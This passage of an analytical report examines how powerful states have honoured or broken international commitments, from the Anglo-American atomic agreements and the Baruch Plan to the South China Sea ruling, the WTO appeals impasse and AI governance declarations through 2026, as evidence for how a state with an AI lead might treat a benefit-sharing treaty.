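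The Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements with Britain still counted in international law, and in 1872 the *Alabama* arbitrators had refused to let Britain excuse a breach of its duties as a neutral by citing gaps in its statutes. But no court heard the British complaint. When Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin said in 1947 that Washington had not observed the arrangements, Ambassador Douglas replied that U.S. law prohibited a full exchange, according to his report, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* (Douglas, 1947).

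Attlee later blamed Congress alone and told MPs that the Truman administration had been fully prepared to carry out the agreements. This contradicts his own cables from 1946, in which he complained, months before the Act passed, that the administration was withholding information. In February 1947 the British diplomat Roger Makins suggested that the United States could at least hand over what it had learned before the Act passed. Acheson recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that he told Makins he could see no legal basis for this. The Act prohibited what the administration was already reluctant to do, and gave it a respectable reason to refuse.

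Secrecy made the promise easier to break. In January 1952 Churchill showed the Quebec Agreement to Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor. According to Churchill's account in Hansard (1954), McMahon replied, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act." By then McMahon had died, and Churchill was defending his own record. In public, McMahon had said only that nobody had told his committee about the agreements and that Congress might now rethink the matter.

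Two senators who learned of the agreement earlier, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were alarmed that Britain could veto the use of an American weapon, and pressed the State Department to end the veto. If Roosevelt had told Congress about the agreement in 1943, it might have approved the exchange of information and refused the veto, or rejected both. Either way, Britain would have known which terms Congress accepted before it gave up its own projects.

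### What Britain could do about it

Britain had uranium ore that the United States needed. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally. Britain had no large plants yet, so its share piled up while the American programme ran short. The shortage led the United States to resume negotiations with Britain in late 1947.

But Britain needed American money even more. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the secretary of defence and the two senators discussed the coming talks in November 1947. The State Department wanted to scrap the British veto and move most of Britain's 3,250 tons of uranium to North America. Vandenberg warned that if the talks failed, he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain under the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe.

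At the first meeting, a British official asked what would become of the wartime agreements. The senior American, Robert Lovett, answered that the governments should try to "get these out of the way," according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947). In January 1948 a new arrangement replaced them with Britain's consent. Britain gave up its veto and most of the available ore, and received information in nine limited fields in return. Like Russia's Black Sea declaration, the American breach ended in a lawful renegotiation.

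Britain tried to recover some say over the bomb in December 1950, when Attlee flew to Washington because he feared that Truman might use it in the Korean War. *Memorandum for the Record* (Jessup, 1950) notes that Truman promised not to consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman refused, saying that writing could not improve a man's word.

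Truman's advisers had recommended that he accept no restriction on American action, and the next day they drafted a communiqué that expressed only his desire to keep Attlee informed. They then asked the British to delete his promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own files.

Britain had meanwhile decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. It tested one in October 1952 and a successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Sputnik alarmed American officials and made allied science look more valuable. In 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own weapons. Only Britain met that condition, and it signed a Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States that July.

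Britain thus regained cooperation once it needed American help less and could offer more in return. Such reciprocity would not help the loser under the sharing treaty, because China could not expect to receive its 5,000 units by first earning 5,000 of its own.

### The offer to give up the bomb

The United States was more cautious about using its lead against the Soviet Union. It even offered to give up the bomb, on conditions that its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented to the UN in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed an international authority that would control uranium supplies and run every dangerous atomic plant. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to avoid being punished. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once this system was working.

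The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before inspections began. The order mattered because neither side trusted the other to complete a bargain after getting what it wanted. The American plan would have required Moscow to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had its weapons and could halt the process at any stage. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what was happening inside the Soviet Union. Baruch said that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it," but a country being asked not to build one needed that reassurance too.

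Neither side changed its position in six months of debate. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union abstained when the UN commission voted on the plan on 31 December 1946, after which the plan was effectively dead. A better order of steps might not have saved it, because documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

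The Baruch Plan is limited evidence of American restraint. The United States offered to surrender its monopoly, but on terms that let it disarm last, and the Senate would have had to approve any treaty. The United States also kept making bombs, and tested two of them in the Pacific in July 1946 while the talks continued.

### Proposals for preventive war

Some people wanted the United States to use the monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would destroy any untrusted state's ability to make atomic weapons. In April 1948 Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless Soviet forces left Berlin and eastern Germany.

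The most public calls for preventive war came after the Soviet test. In an August 1950 speech, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the White House disowned the speech. A week later General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, lost his post after telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites if ordered to. Fearon's model of preventive war helps explain the timing, since the United States was now losing power relative to the Soviet Union.

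Truman said in a broadcast on 1 September 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. A preventive attack on the Soviet Union would also have violated the UN Charter, but NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy from spring 1950, argued against one on other grounds. It concluded that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The United States complied with the Charter's ban on aggression, but the Charter may have had little influence on its decision.

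### Whether a norm or a shortage of bombs explains the restraint

Until 1949 the monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. Figures collected by the historian David Alan Rosenberg show that the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None was assembled, and a crew of about 40 needed two days to put one together. In 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned nuclear attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the bombs would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not seriously slow a Soviet advance into Western Europe. American leaders therefore had a strong practical reason not to start a war, since they would probably lose the allies they wanted to protect.

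The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gives more weight to morality. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), she argues that a norm against using nuclear weapons began to form in these years. Truman stopped the atomic bombing of Japan on 10 August 1945 and told his cabinet that he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, he told advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon because it killed women, children and unarmed people. The UN had also begun to treat atomic bombs as a separate class of weapon. Its January 1946 resolution called for eliminating them along with other weapons "adaptable to mass destruction."

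The norm against using nuclear weapons was still weak among the public and in the armed forces. In a poll for *Fortune* magazine in late 1945, nearly a quarter of Americans wished their country had dropped more atomic bombs before Japan could surrender. By 1949 American war plans began with atomic attacks on Soviet cities. Truman was uncomfortable with using the bomb, but his discomfort affected who could order an attack more than what the military planned. He kept the decision, and at first the bombs themselves, in civilian hands.

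The shortage of bombs and the strength of the Soviet army are enough to explain why the United States did not attack during its monopoly, but they explain less about the years that followed. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons, perhaps ten times as many as the Soviet Union, and it had not used any in Korea, even when Chinese troops drove its army into a long retreat. Tannenwald's argument is stronger for this period, although allied leaders such as Attlee also objected, and the Soviet Union could by then have retaliated against Europe.

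A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have no such practical reasons for restraint. The American record is better evidence of how a state would behave if it had a large lead but its rivals could still do serious damage. Such a state might well leave its rivals alone but refuse to share its technology.

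## What powerful states do with rulings against them: the South China Sea and the WTO

Britain had no court to complain to when the United States stopped sharing atomic research. The Philippines had one when it accused China of breaking the law of the sea, and governments can challenge American tariffs at the World Trade Organization (WTO). China and the United States have both lost important cases. China rejected the ruling against it. The United States left the WTO's appeals court without judges, so a ruling it appeals never becomes binding.

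### The Philippines' case

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives each coastal state sole control of fishing and drilling in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. China and the Philippines have both joined it. China also claims rights inside the "nine-dash line," which encloses most of the South China Sea and runs close to the Philippine coast. In 2012 Chinese ships took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 120 nautical miles from the main Philippine island, and in January 2013 the Philippines began arbitration against China.

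States that join the Convention agree in advance to let a tribunal decide many disputes about it. China refused to take part or appoint an arbitrator, but the case went ahead because the Convention lets the president of a separate court fill empty seats. He named four of the five arbitrators. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's summary of the case, *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), the arbitrators treated China's public statements as a formal objection and held a separate hearing on whether they had jurisdiction. They also appointed their own experts and obtained records from British and French archives to test the Philippines' claims.

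On 12 July 2016 the arbitrators ruled unanimously for the Philippines on most points. They found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights to resources inside the nine-dash line, because any such rights had ended wherever they conflicted with the Convention's economic zones. They also found that none of the Spratly Islands could naturally support a stable community or an economy of its own, so none had an economic zone. Some of the disputed sea therefore lay in the Philippine zone alone, and China had acted unlawfully there by building an artificial island and interfering with fishing and oil exploration. The arbitrators did not decide who owned any island or draw any boundary.

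### China's legal argument

China says the tribunal had no right to hear the case. It argues that the dispute was really about who owns the islands, which the Convention does not cover, and about where the two countries' maritime zones meet, which China had excluded from arbitration in 2006, as the Convention allows. China also says the two governments had already agreed to settle the dispute by negotiation. According to a legal critique published by China Daily (2018), the arbitrators also decided points the Philippines had not raised, and so violated the principle that a state must consent before a tribunal can judge it.

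The objection has some merit, because once a tribunal has decided that an island has no economic zone, there is much less of a boundary left to negotiate. But under Article 288 of the Convention, the tribunal itself decides disputes about its jurisdiction, and China accepted that article when it joined.

China's foreign ministry restated its position in July 2026, and Newsgd's *China issues statement on certain countries' playing up* (2026) prints the full text. The ministry called the ruling "nothing but a worthless piece of paper" and accused the arbitrators of violating the rule that agreements must be kept. It also asked whether the governments that support the ruling had given up the maritime zones around their own small islands. The question is awkward for Japan, which claims a zone around Okinotori, a Pacific reef with only two tiny rocks above water at high tide.

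### What China did after the ruling

A government can reject a ruling in public and still change its behaviour. In *Failing or Incomplete* (July 2019), the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of the Washington think tank CSIS, compared Chinese conduct with 11 parts of the ruling to see whether China had done this.

| Subject of the finding | Chinese conduct by July 2019 | In line with the ruling? |
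|---|---|---|
| Historic rights in the nine-dash line | Still claimed them, but mentioned the line less | No |
| No economic zones around Scarborough or the Spratlys | Left its exact claim vague | Unclear |
| Second Thomas Shoal | Patrolled there and harassed a Philippine supply mission | No |
| Mischief Reef | Kept its naval and air base | No |
| Oil and gas at Reed Bank | Blocked Philippine exploration | No |
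| Fishing rules in the Philippine zone | Announced a fishing ban every summer | No |
| Chinese boats in the Philippine zone | Let hundreds operate under coast guard supervision | No |
| Filipino fishing at Scarborough | Allowed it outside the lagoon | Yes |
| Harvesting of giant clams | Tolerated its return after a lull | No |
| Reef damage from island-building | Had finished dredging in the Spratlys | Yes |
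| Dangerous manoeuvres at sea | Continued them | No |

China's compliance on these two points shows little respect for the ruling. It stopped building islands in the Spratlys after running out of room for new landfill. It let Filipinos fish at Scarborough Shoal, apparently as a favour to Rodrigo Duterte. He had become president of the Philippines just before the ruling and played it down in the hope of better relations with China. Duterte later claimed that, in return, he had secretly agreed to ignore Chinese fishing in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone.

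Relations at sea have worsened since then. Fulcrum's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail* describes collisions and water-cannon attacks as familiar, particularly around Second Thomas and Scarborough Shoals. In September 2025 China approved a nature reserve at Scarborough, which CSIS's *Come Hague or High Seas* puts at more than 8,600 acres. Manila called the reserve a pretext for occupying the shoal. In June 2026 Philippine authorities found a floating platform there with what looked like an antenna. China described its activities as scientific research, and the platform was later gone.

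China has also punished people who rely on the ruling or defend Philippine claims. Collinson (2026) reports that it began with former officials and moved on to serving ones. In 2025 China banned a former senator who had written the Philippines' law on its maritime zones. In February 2026 it banned 16 local officials, and in June it sanctioned the defence secretary and his family.

There is weaker evidence of quiet adjustment. China had previously drawn a single line around the Paracels, another island group, as if it were an archipelagic state such as Indonesia. When it announced a line at Scarborough in 2024, it enclosed only the shoal, although it regards the shoal as part of a larger group. Fulcrum's *Still Legally Relevant* interprets this as a shift toward the Convention's own categories. A simpler explanation may be that the rest of that group is permanently under water. China also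 used the new line to strengthen its hold on the shoal.

The ruling seems to have influenced China's neighbours more than China. Malaysia in 2019 and Vietnam in 2024 submitted claims to the seabed that make sense only if the Paracels have no exclusive economic zones. The tribunal had not ruled on the Paracels, so both governments appear to have extended its reasoning to them.

Foreign governments have mostly responded with statements. Fourteen of them, including the United States and Japan, marked the ruling's tenth anniversary with Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on the 10th anniversary of the Philippines-China South China Sea* (2026). The United States, which has never joined the Convention, restricted exports to 24 Chinese companies in 2020 for helping to build the islands, but no major trading partner cut off trade with China over the ruling. China suffered a larger setback militarily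 when Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, gave American forces access to four more Philippine bases in 2023.

### How the United States emptied the trade court

The WTO's members gave it an unusually strong court system when they founded it in 1995. A government that thinks another has broken the trade rules must first try to negotiate a settlement. If that fails, it can ask for a panel, usually of three experts, to rule on the dispute. The loser can then appeal to the Appellate Body, as *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill, 2021) explains. After an appeal, the ruling becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. If the loser does not comply, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs.

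The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members hear each appeal. Members serve four-year terms that the WTO can renew once. The WTO makes these appointments by consensus, so any government can block them.

The Obama administration refused to support second terms on the WTO's Appellate Body for an American member in 2011 and a South Korean member in 2016. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, which left the body unable to hear new appeals. The last member left in November 2020. The Biden administration continued to block appointments, and so has the second Trump administration.

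American officials say they are defending what WTO members actually agreed to. They complain that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, let its own members finish cases after their terms had ended, and gave opinions on questions it did not need to answer. METI, Japan's trade ministry, lists two further complaints: that the Appellate Body reviewed the meaning of WTO members' domestic laws, and that it treated its earlier decisions as precedents.

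Several of these complaints stem from a dispute over how to measure dumping, which means selling goods abroad for less than at home. Suppose a foreign company charges $100 for a steel beam at home and sells two in the United States, one for $90 and one for $110. On average, it has not dumped anything. American officials used to count the $90 sale as $10 of dumping and the $110 sale as zero, which made the average $5 a beam and justified a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this practice, known as zeroing. The United States replied that the WTO's anti-dumping agreement did not mention zeroing and required panels to accept any permissible reading by a national authority. Many trade lawyers who support the Appellate Body think the United States had a reasonable case on this point.

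The remedy is harder to defend. In 2019 WTO members drafted a decision that would have reaffirmed the deadline, narrowed the scope of appeals and stated that rulings do not create binding precedents. The United States rejected it, saying that new wording would not help until members understood why the Appellate Body had ignored the existing wording.

It is arguable whether blocking appointments is itself a breach. Colombia, which speaks for the members that want the seats filled, says the rules oblige governments to fill vacancies as they arise. But the same rules require consensus, and none clearly obliges a government to join one. China could not block the appointment of arbitrators in its dispute with the Philippines, because someone else could appoint them.

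### Appeals "into the void"

A WTO panel's ruling cannot become binding while an appeal is pending. Because there is nobody to hear appeals, a government that loses can suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis 2024) points out that this is a legal way to avoid the consequences of losing. The winner cannot get permission to retaliate until the appeals are over, and WTO remedies do not cover past harm, so the loser faces no penalty for the delay.

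At the end of 2022, the WTO counted 25 disputes with appeals pending. By April 2025, 32 panel rulings were unresolved because they had been appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases, according to the encyclopedia entry *Appellate Body*. Eleven came from cases against the United States and two from cases it had brought, so the United States had probably gained more than it had lost. The other 19 did not involve the United States. Weaker states have also blocked rulings this way, including Indonesia, which lost a case over its ban on exporting raw nickel.

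In January 2026 a WTO panel upheld a Chinese complaint about American tax credits for clean energy. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) explains that the credits violated three WTO agreements by giving a bonus to projects that used American-made parts. At a meeting on 24 February, the United States appealed the ruling to the WTO's Appellate Body. At the same meeting, it blocked for the 95th time a proposal to start filling the vacancies that keep the Appellate Body from functioning, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026).

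The 102nd proposal to start filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body failed on 24 November 2026. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that Colombia made the proposal for 132 members, and that the United States cited 56 examples of the Appellate Body exceeding its powers between 2000 and 2019. Brazil also asked for a panel on new American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent. The United States objected, which delays a panel only until a second request. Brazil knew that the United States could block any ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, but it went ahead, presumably because a finding in its favour would still be useful in negotiations.

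In 2020 other members, including the European Union and China, set up a substitute called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, or MPIA. The WTO's rules already allowed two governments to send a dispute to arbitration, and the MPIA's members promise to use that option for appeals. WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA* explains that two members in a dispute jointly notify the WTO that they will use this procedure if either appeals. Three arbitrators from a standing group of ten then hear any appeal, and both sides agree to accept the result.

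Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants as of March 2026, counting the European Union as one. They include Britain, Japan, Brazil and Viet Nam, but not the United States, India or Indonesia. China and the Philippines both belong, so China has promised to accept arbitrators' rulings on trade, though it calls an arbitral tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea void. In July 2025 MPIA arbitrators ruled largely against China in a European complaint about its patent courts. China therefore objects to certain kinds of ruling rather than to all arbitration, and trade rulings rarely concern territory.

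Since 2021, EU law has also allowed the European Union to retaliate without a final WTO ruling when another government appeals to the defunct Appellate Body and refuses arbitration. That option is much more useful to a market of about 450 million people than to a small country.

### American compliance before the shutdown

For most of the WTO's first 25 years, governments that lost cases had a good record of complying with its rulings. William Davey, who once headed its legal division, estimated that they had complied in more than 80 percent of cases in the first decade. The United States complied in many cases, but often slowly. In November 2026 it was still submitting progress reports on a 2001 ruling about duties on Japanese steel.

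How it responded depended partly on who had won:

- In 2003 President George W. Bush lifted tariffs on steel after the European Union threatened to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, many of them from states that mattered in the next election.
- In December 2015 Congress repealed a law on meat labels less than two weeks after arbitrators allowed Canada and Mexico to retaliate by about $1 billion a year.
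- Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies and received permission to retaliate. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year to support Brazilian cotton growers while it kept most of the subsidies, and in 2014 it settled the case for another $300 million.
- Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on internet gambling. In 2007 arbitrators let it suspend $21 million a year of American copyrights and other intellectual property. It has never done so, and the United States has never complied.

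In the gambling case, the United States said it had never meant to open its gambling market and had drafted its promise badly. It withdrew the promise through a lawful procedure that required it to offer compensation to the countries affected. It reached agreements with the European Union, Japan and Canada, but not with Antigua.

These four cases fit the theory that retaliation drives compliance, but domestic politics matters too. The legal scholars Rachel Brewster and Adam Chilton studied WTO cases against the United States and found that it complied more often and more quickly when the president could act alone than when Congress had to change a law.

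### Nicaragua's victory in The Hague

The United States has also rejected a ruling outright. In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining Nicaraguan harbours and arming the contras, rebels trying to overthrow the government. Three days earlier, the United States had announced that it no longer accepted the Court's jurisdiction over disputes with Central American states. But it had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance, so the Court took the case.

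Unlike China, the United States appeared in court to contest jurisdiction. It argued that Nicaragua had never properly accepted the Court's jurisdiction and that a continuing armed conflict was a matter for the UN Security Council. It also claimed to be helping El Salvador defend itself against rebels supplied by Nicaragua. When the judges decided to hear the case, the United States withdrew from the proceedings. In October 1985 it ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

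The International Court of Justice ruled in June 1986 that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua, and that it owed compensation. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, dissented, accusing his colleagues of overlooking what Nicaragua had done in El Salvador. That October the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and President Reagan signed a law giving the contras another $100 million. Congress stopped military aid to the contras in 1988, more because of the Iran-Contra scandal and a regional peace plan than because of the judgment. Nicaragua's next government, which had American support and needed American aid, dropped the claim for compensation in 1991.

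The American and Chinese cases followed a similar course. Each government denied that the judges had jurisdiction and stayed away from the hearings on the merits. In both cases, a friendlier president of the other country later stopped pressing the ruling. The Philippines has taken up its ruling again under Marcos, but Nicaragua formally abandoned its claim.

### Whether strong states comply less

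In July 2016 the American political scientist Graham Allison wrote that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling that, in its own view, infringed its sovereignty or national security. The claim is a useful corrective to official speeches about respecting the law, but the words "in its own view" make it hard to disprove. A government that complies with a ruling can always say that the ruling did not infringe its sovereignty or security, as Britain might have said when it paid the *Alabama* award.

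Russia's conduct in another case under the Convention on the Law of the Sea is a partial exception. In 2013 it seized a Dutch-registered Greenpeace ship and refused to take part when the Netherlands went to court. The judges ordered Russia to free the ship and its crew. Russia freed the crew a month later under a new amnesty law and the ship the next summer, without acknowledging that it was complying with the order. Arbitrators later awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million, and in 2019 Russia agreed to pay half of it. States can easily make this kind of adjustment when it requires little of them and gets little attention at home.

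Some states that are strong only relative to their neighbours have accepted much larger losses. In 2014 arbitrators using the same procedure as in the Philippine case gave Bangladesh about three-quarters of the sea it disputed with India, and India accepted the result. Nigeria handed the oil-rich Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, a much weaker country, after losing at the International Court of Justice in 2002, though the transfer took until 2008 and needed help from the United Nations. Neither India nor Nigeria had a Security Council veto, and both had reasons to want calmer borders.

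In 2003 the political scientists Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt compared what rich and developing countries obtained when they filed trade complaints against other countries. Under the GATT, the WTO's weaker predecessor, rich complainants won full concessions in 40 percent of cases and developing ones in 36 percent. Under the WTO the shares were 74 and 50 percent. The WTO's stronger court thus helped both groups but widened the gap between them. Busch and Reinhardt attributed much of the gap to legal expertise, since rich countries were better at getting a good settlement before any ruling. Rich countries' power over the other side may therefore explain less of the gap than it seems to.

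All such comparisons have a selection problem like the one Downs and colleagues found in treaties. Governments mostly agree to let judges decide matters on which they could accept losing. Powerful states are especially careful, so the cases decided against them without their consent tend to be unusually hard. A low compliance rate in those cases is more relevant to a promise worth half the gains from AI, which would be as hard a case as any. It would not show that great powers ignore courts in general.

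### What a larger lead would change

China and the United States defied rulings while they depended on other countries for trade and security. China sold goods to most of the countries that criticised it in 2026, and the United States blocked WTO appointments that its closest allies wanted. As with Britain's blockade, this dependence restrained them only where partners were willing to use it as leverage, and none of China's major customers considered Scarborough Shoal worth a trade war.

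Both governments nevertheless made an effort to defend their conduct in legal terms. China published long legal arguments and was still answering its critics ten years later. The United States listed what it considered the Appellate Body's errors, and its diplomats explained the same veto at meetings every month. Both governments may have done this because they still needed partners, whom a good argument could reassure. Collinson's account supports this explanation for China, which tries to stop Manila from using the ruling to attract allies. A state with an overwhelming AI lead would have less to fear from such alliances and so less reason to defend itself legally. But officials may also make legal arguments out of habit or to satisfy colleagues at home, and they could continue to do so for some time after their state gained such a lead.

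The WTO record suggests that a court would do little to enforce the sharing treaty if the United States did not depend on trade with China. Suppose that China won a ruling for its 5,000 units and the right to retaliate until the United States complied. In 2003 the threat of European tariffs led President Bush to lift his steel tariffs because his voters' jobs depended on sales to Europe. If American factories no longer needed Chinese customers or materials, China could enforce its ruling only about as well as Antigua could enforce its own.

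## How leading AI states have treated AI commitments since 2023

Neither the United States nor China has bound itself on AI with a treaty like the one that lets Brazil challenge American tariffs at the WTO. Since 2023 they have joined, declined or dropped more than a dozen international texts on AI. Only one is a treaty, a Council of Europe convention that the United States has signed but not ratified and China has not signed.

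The table lists the main texts. "Accepted" means a government let a UN resolution pass without a vote. A dash means the text was for states only or for other parties.

| Date | Text | Binding? | United States | China | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | No | Joined | Joined | Joined | – |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | No | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined |
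| Nov 2023 | American declaration on military AI | No | Joined | Did not join | Joined | – |
| Mar 2024 | UN resolution on safe AI, drafted by the United States | No | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | – |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | No | Joined | Did not join | Joined | Joined |
| Jul 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity, drafted by China | No | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | – |
| Sep 2024 | Council of Europe AI convention | Yes, once ratified | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
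| Sep 2024 | Blueprint on military AI, Seoul | No | Joined | Did not join | Joined | – |
| Nov 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | No | Joined | Joined | – | – |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | No | Refused | Joined | Refused | Joined |
| Feb 2026 | Statement on military AI, A Coruña | No | Did not join | Did not join | Joined | – |
| Feb 2026 | UN vote to appoint a scientific panel | No duties for states | Against | For | For | – |
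| Feb 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | No | Joined | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Sep 2026 | Channel for reporting AI incidents | No | Joined | Joined | – | – |
| Nov 2026 | San Francisco Declaration on supply chains | No | Joined | Did not join | Joined | Expected to join |

### Broad agreement in 2023 and 2024

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and resolved to study the risks together. The declaration set no deadline and no standard for judging whether a government had complied. A smaller group, without China, also agreed at the summit that governments should help test powerful models before release.

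In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU came closest to setting a deadline. They said in Seoul that they would work on thresholds for severe AI risk, such as a model's ability to help terrorists make biological weapons, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. China attended the Seoul meeting but did not sign the statement. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, though the ministers had described the proposals as an aim, not a duty.

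In 2024 the United States and China each put forward a General Assembly resolution on AI, and each supported the other's. The American resolution called on governments to make civilian AI safe and to avoid systems that could not operate in line with human rights law. The Chinese resolution called on richer countries to help poorer ones develop AI. Each had well over 100 sponsors. Both resolutions are recommendations, so a government can ignore them without breaking the law.

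The Council of Europe convention opened for signature that September. It requires governments to keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets each decide how to deal with private companies. It excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. Until a signatory ratifies, its only duty is not to defeat the treaty's purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. President Biden left office in January 2025 without sending the convention to the Senate. China is not a Council member and took no part in the drafting, so its absence is weaker evidence of unwillingness to commit than a refusal would be.

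The United States and China had already begun to diverge on military AI. About 60 states, including both, endorsed a general call for responsible use at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. But China did not join the political declaration that the United States launched that year, or the more detailed blueprint that about 60 states endorsed in Seoul in September 2024. Its foreign ministry said only that China would remain open and constructive.

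When Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both governments reported that the two presidents had affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow commitment because it required little of either state. The United States had adopted the same policy in its 2022 nuclear review, and China had no known plan to do otherwise. The commitment would become deeper if AI made very fast retaliation valuable, but nobody outside either government could check whether that government was still complying.

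### What changed with the American government

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had required AI companies to report their safety tests to the government. Three weeks later, the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's statement, which called for AI to be inclusive, ethical and safe. About 60 governments, including China, signed it. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry and that the United States meant to stay ahead.

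Britain also refused to sign, for almost the opposite reason. Its government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. It denied that it was following Washington. Whether or not it was, its refusal shows that states other than the leader also decline to sign.

Both countries also renamed the institutes they had set up around the time of the Bletchley summit. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes continued to test models. The American testing arrangements of June 2026, described earlier, arguably go further than what the Bletchley group agreed to, but the United States adopted them on its own and can drop them without any other country's consent.

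Washington can easily set aside a non-binding text, as its memorandum with Britain shows. In September 2025 the two governments agreed to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. In December the United States suspended the work because it wanted British concessions on other trade matters. Britain had no legal complaint because the memorandum did not bind either side.

In February 2026 the United States joined nearly 90 other governments and organisations, including China, in endorsing a summit declaration in New Delhi that described its measures as voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The administration seems willing to sign declarations that call only for what it already intends to do.

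Earlier that month, both powers did not sign a statement on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 governments present signed it, among them Britain, France and Germany. The Dutch defence minister compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants restraint but fears that its rivals will move ahead if it holds back.

### Votes the United States could not block

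The General Assembly decides by vote, so the United States cannot block its decisions single-handedly, the way it blocked appointments at the WTO. In August 2025, the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on how to govern it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Neither can give orders to governments. The panel writes an annual report on AI's risks and benefits. The dialogue is a forum for governments, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

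The United States let that resolution through without a vote, but six months later it demanded a vote on the appointment of the panel's 40 members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that it objected strongly to the panel's creation and regarded the panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* notes that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The panel was formed despite American opposition, but it does little to constrain the United States because it can only publish reports.

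A second vote, in November 2026, divided governments differently. A General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists the co-sponsors as Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and quotes a clause on protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system. It reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, reports 47. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

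Both the EU and the United States objected to this draft. European governments had supported the scientific panel nine months earlier, so they probably objected more to the draft and its sponsors than to UN involvement. A state that votes against a UN text on AI may therefore still support international rules.

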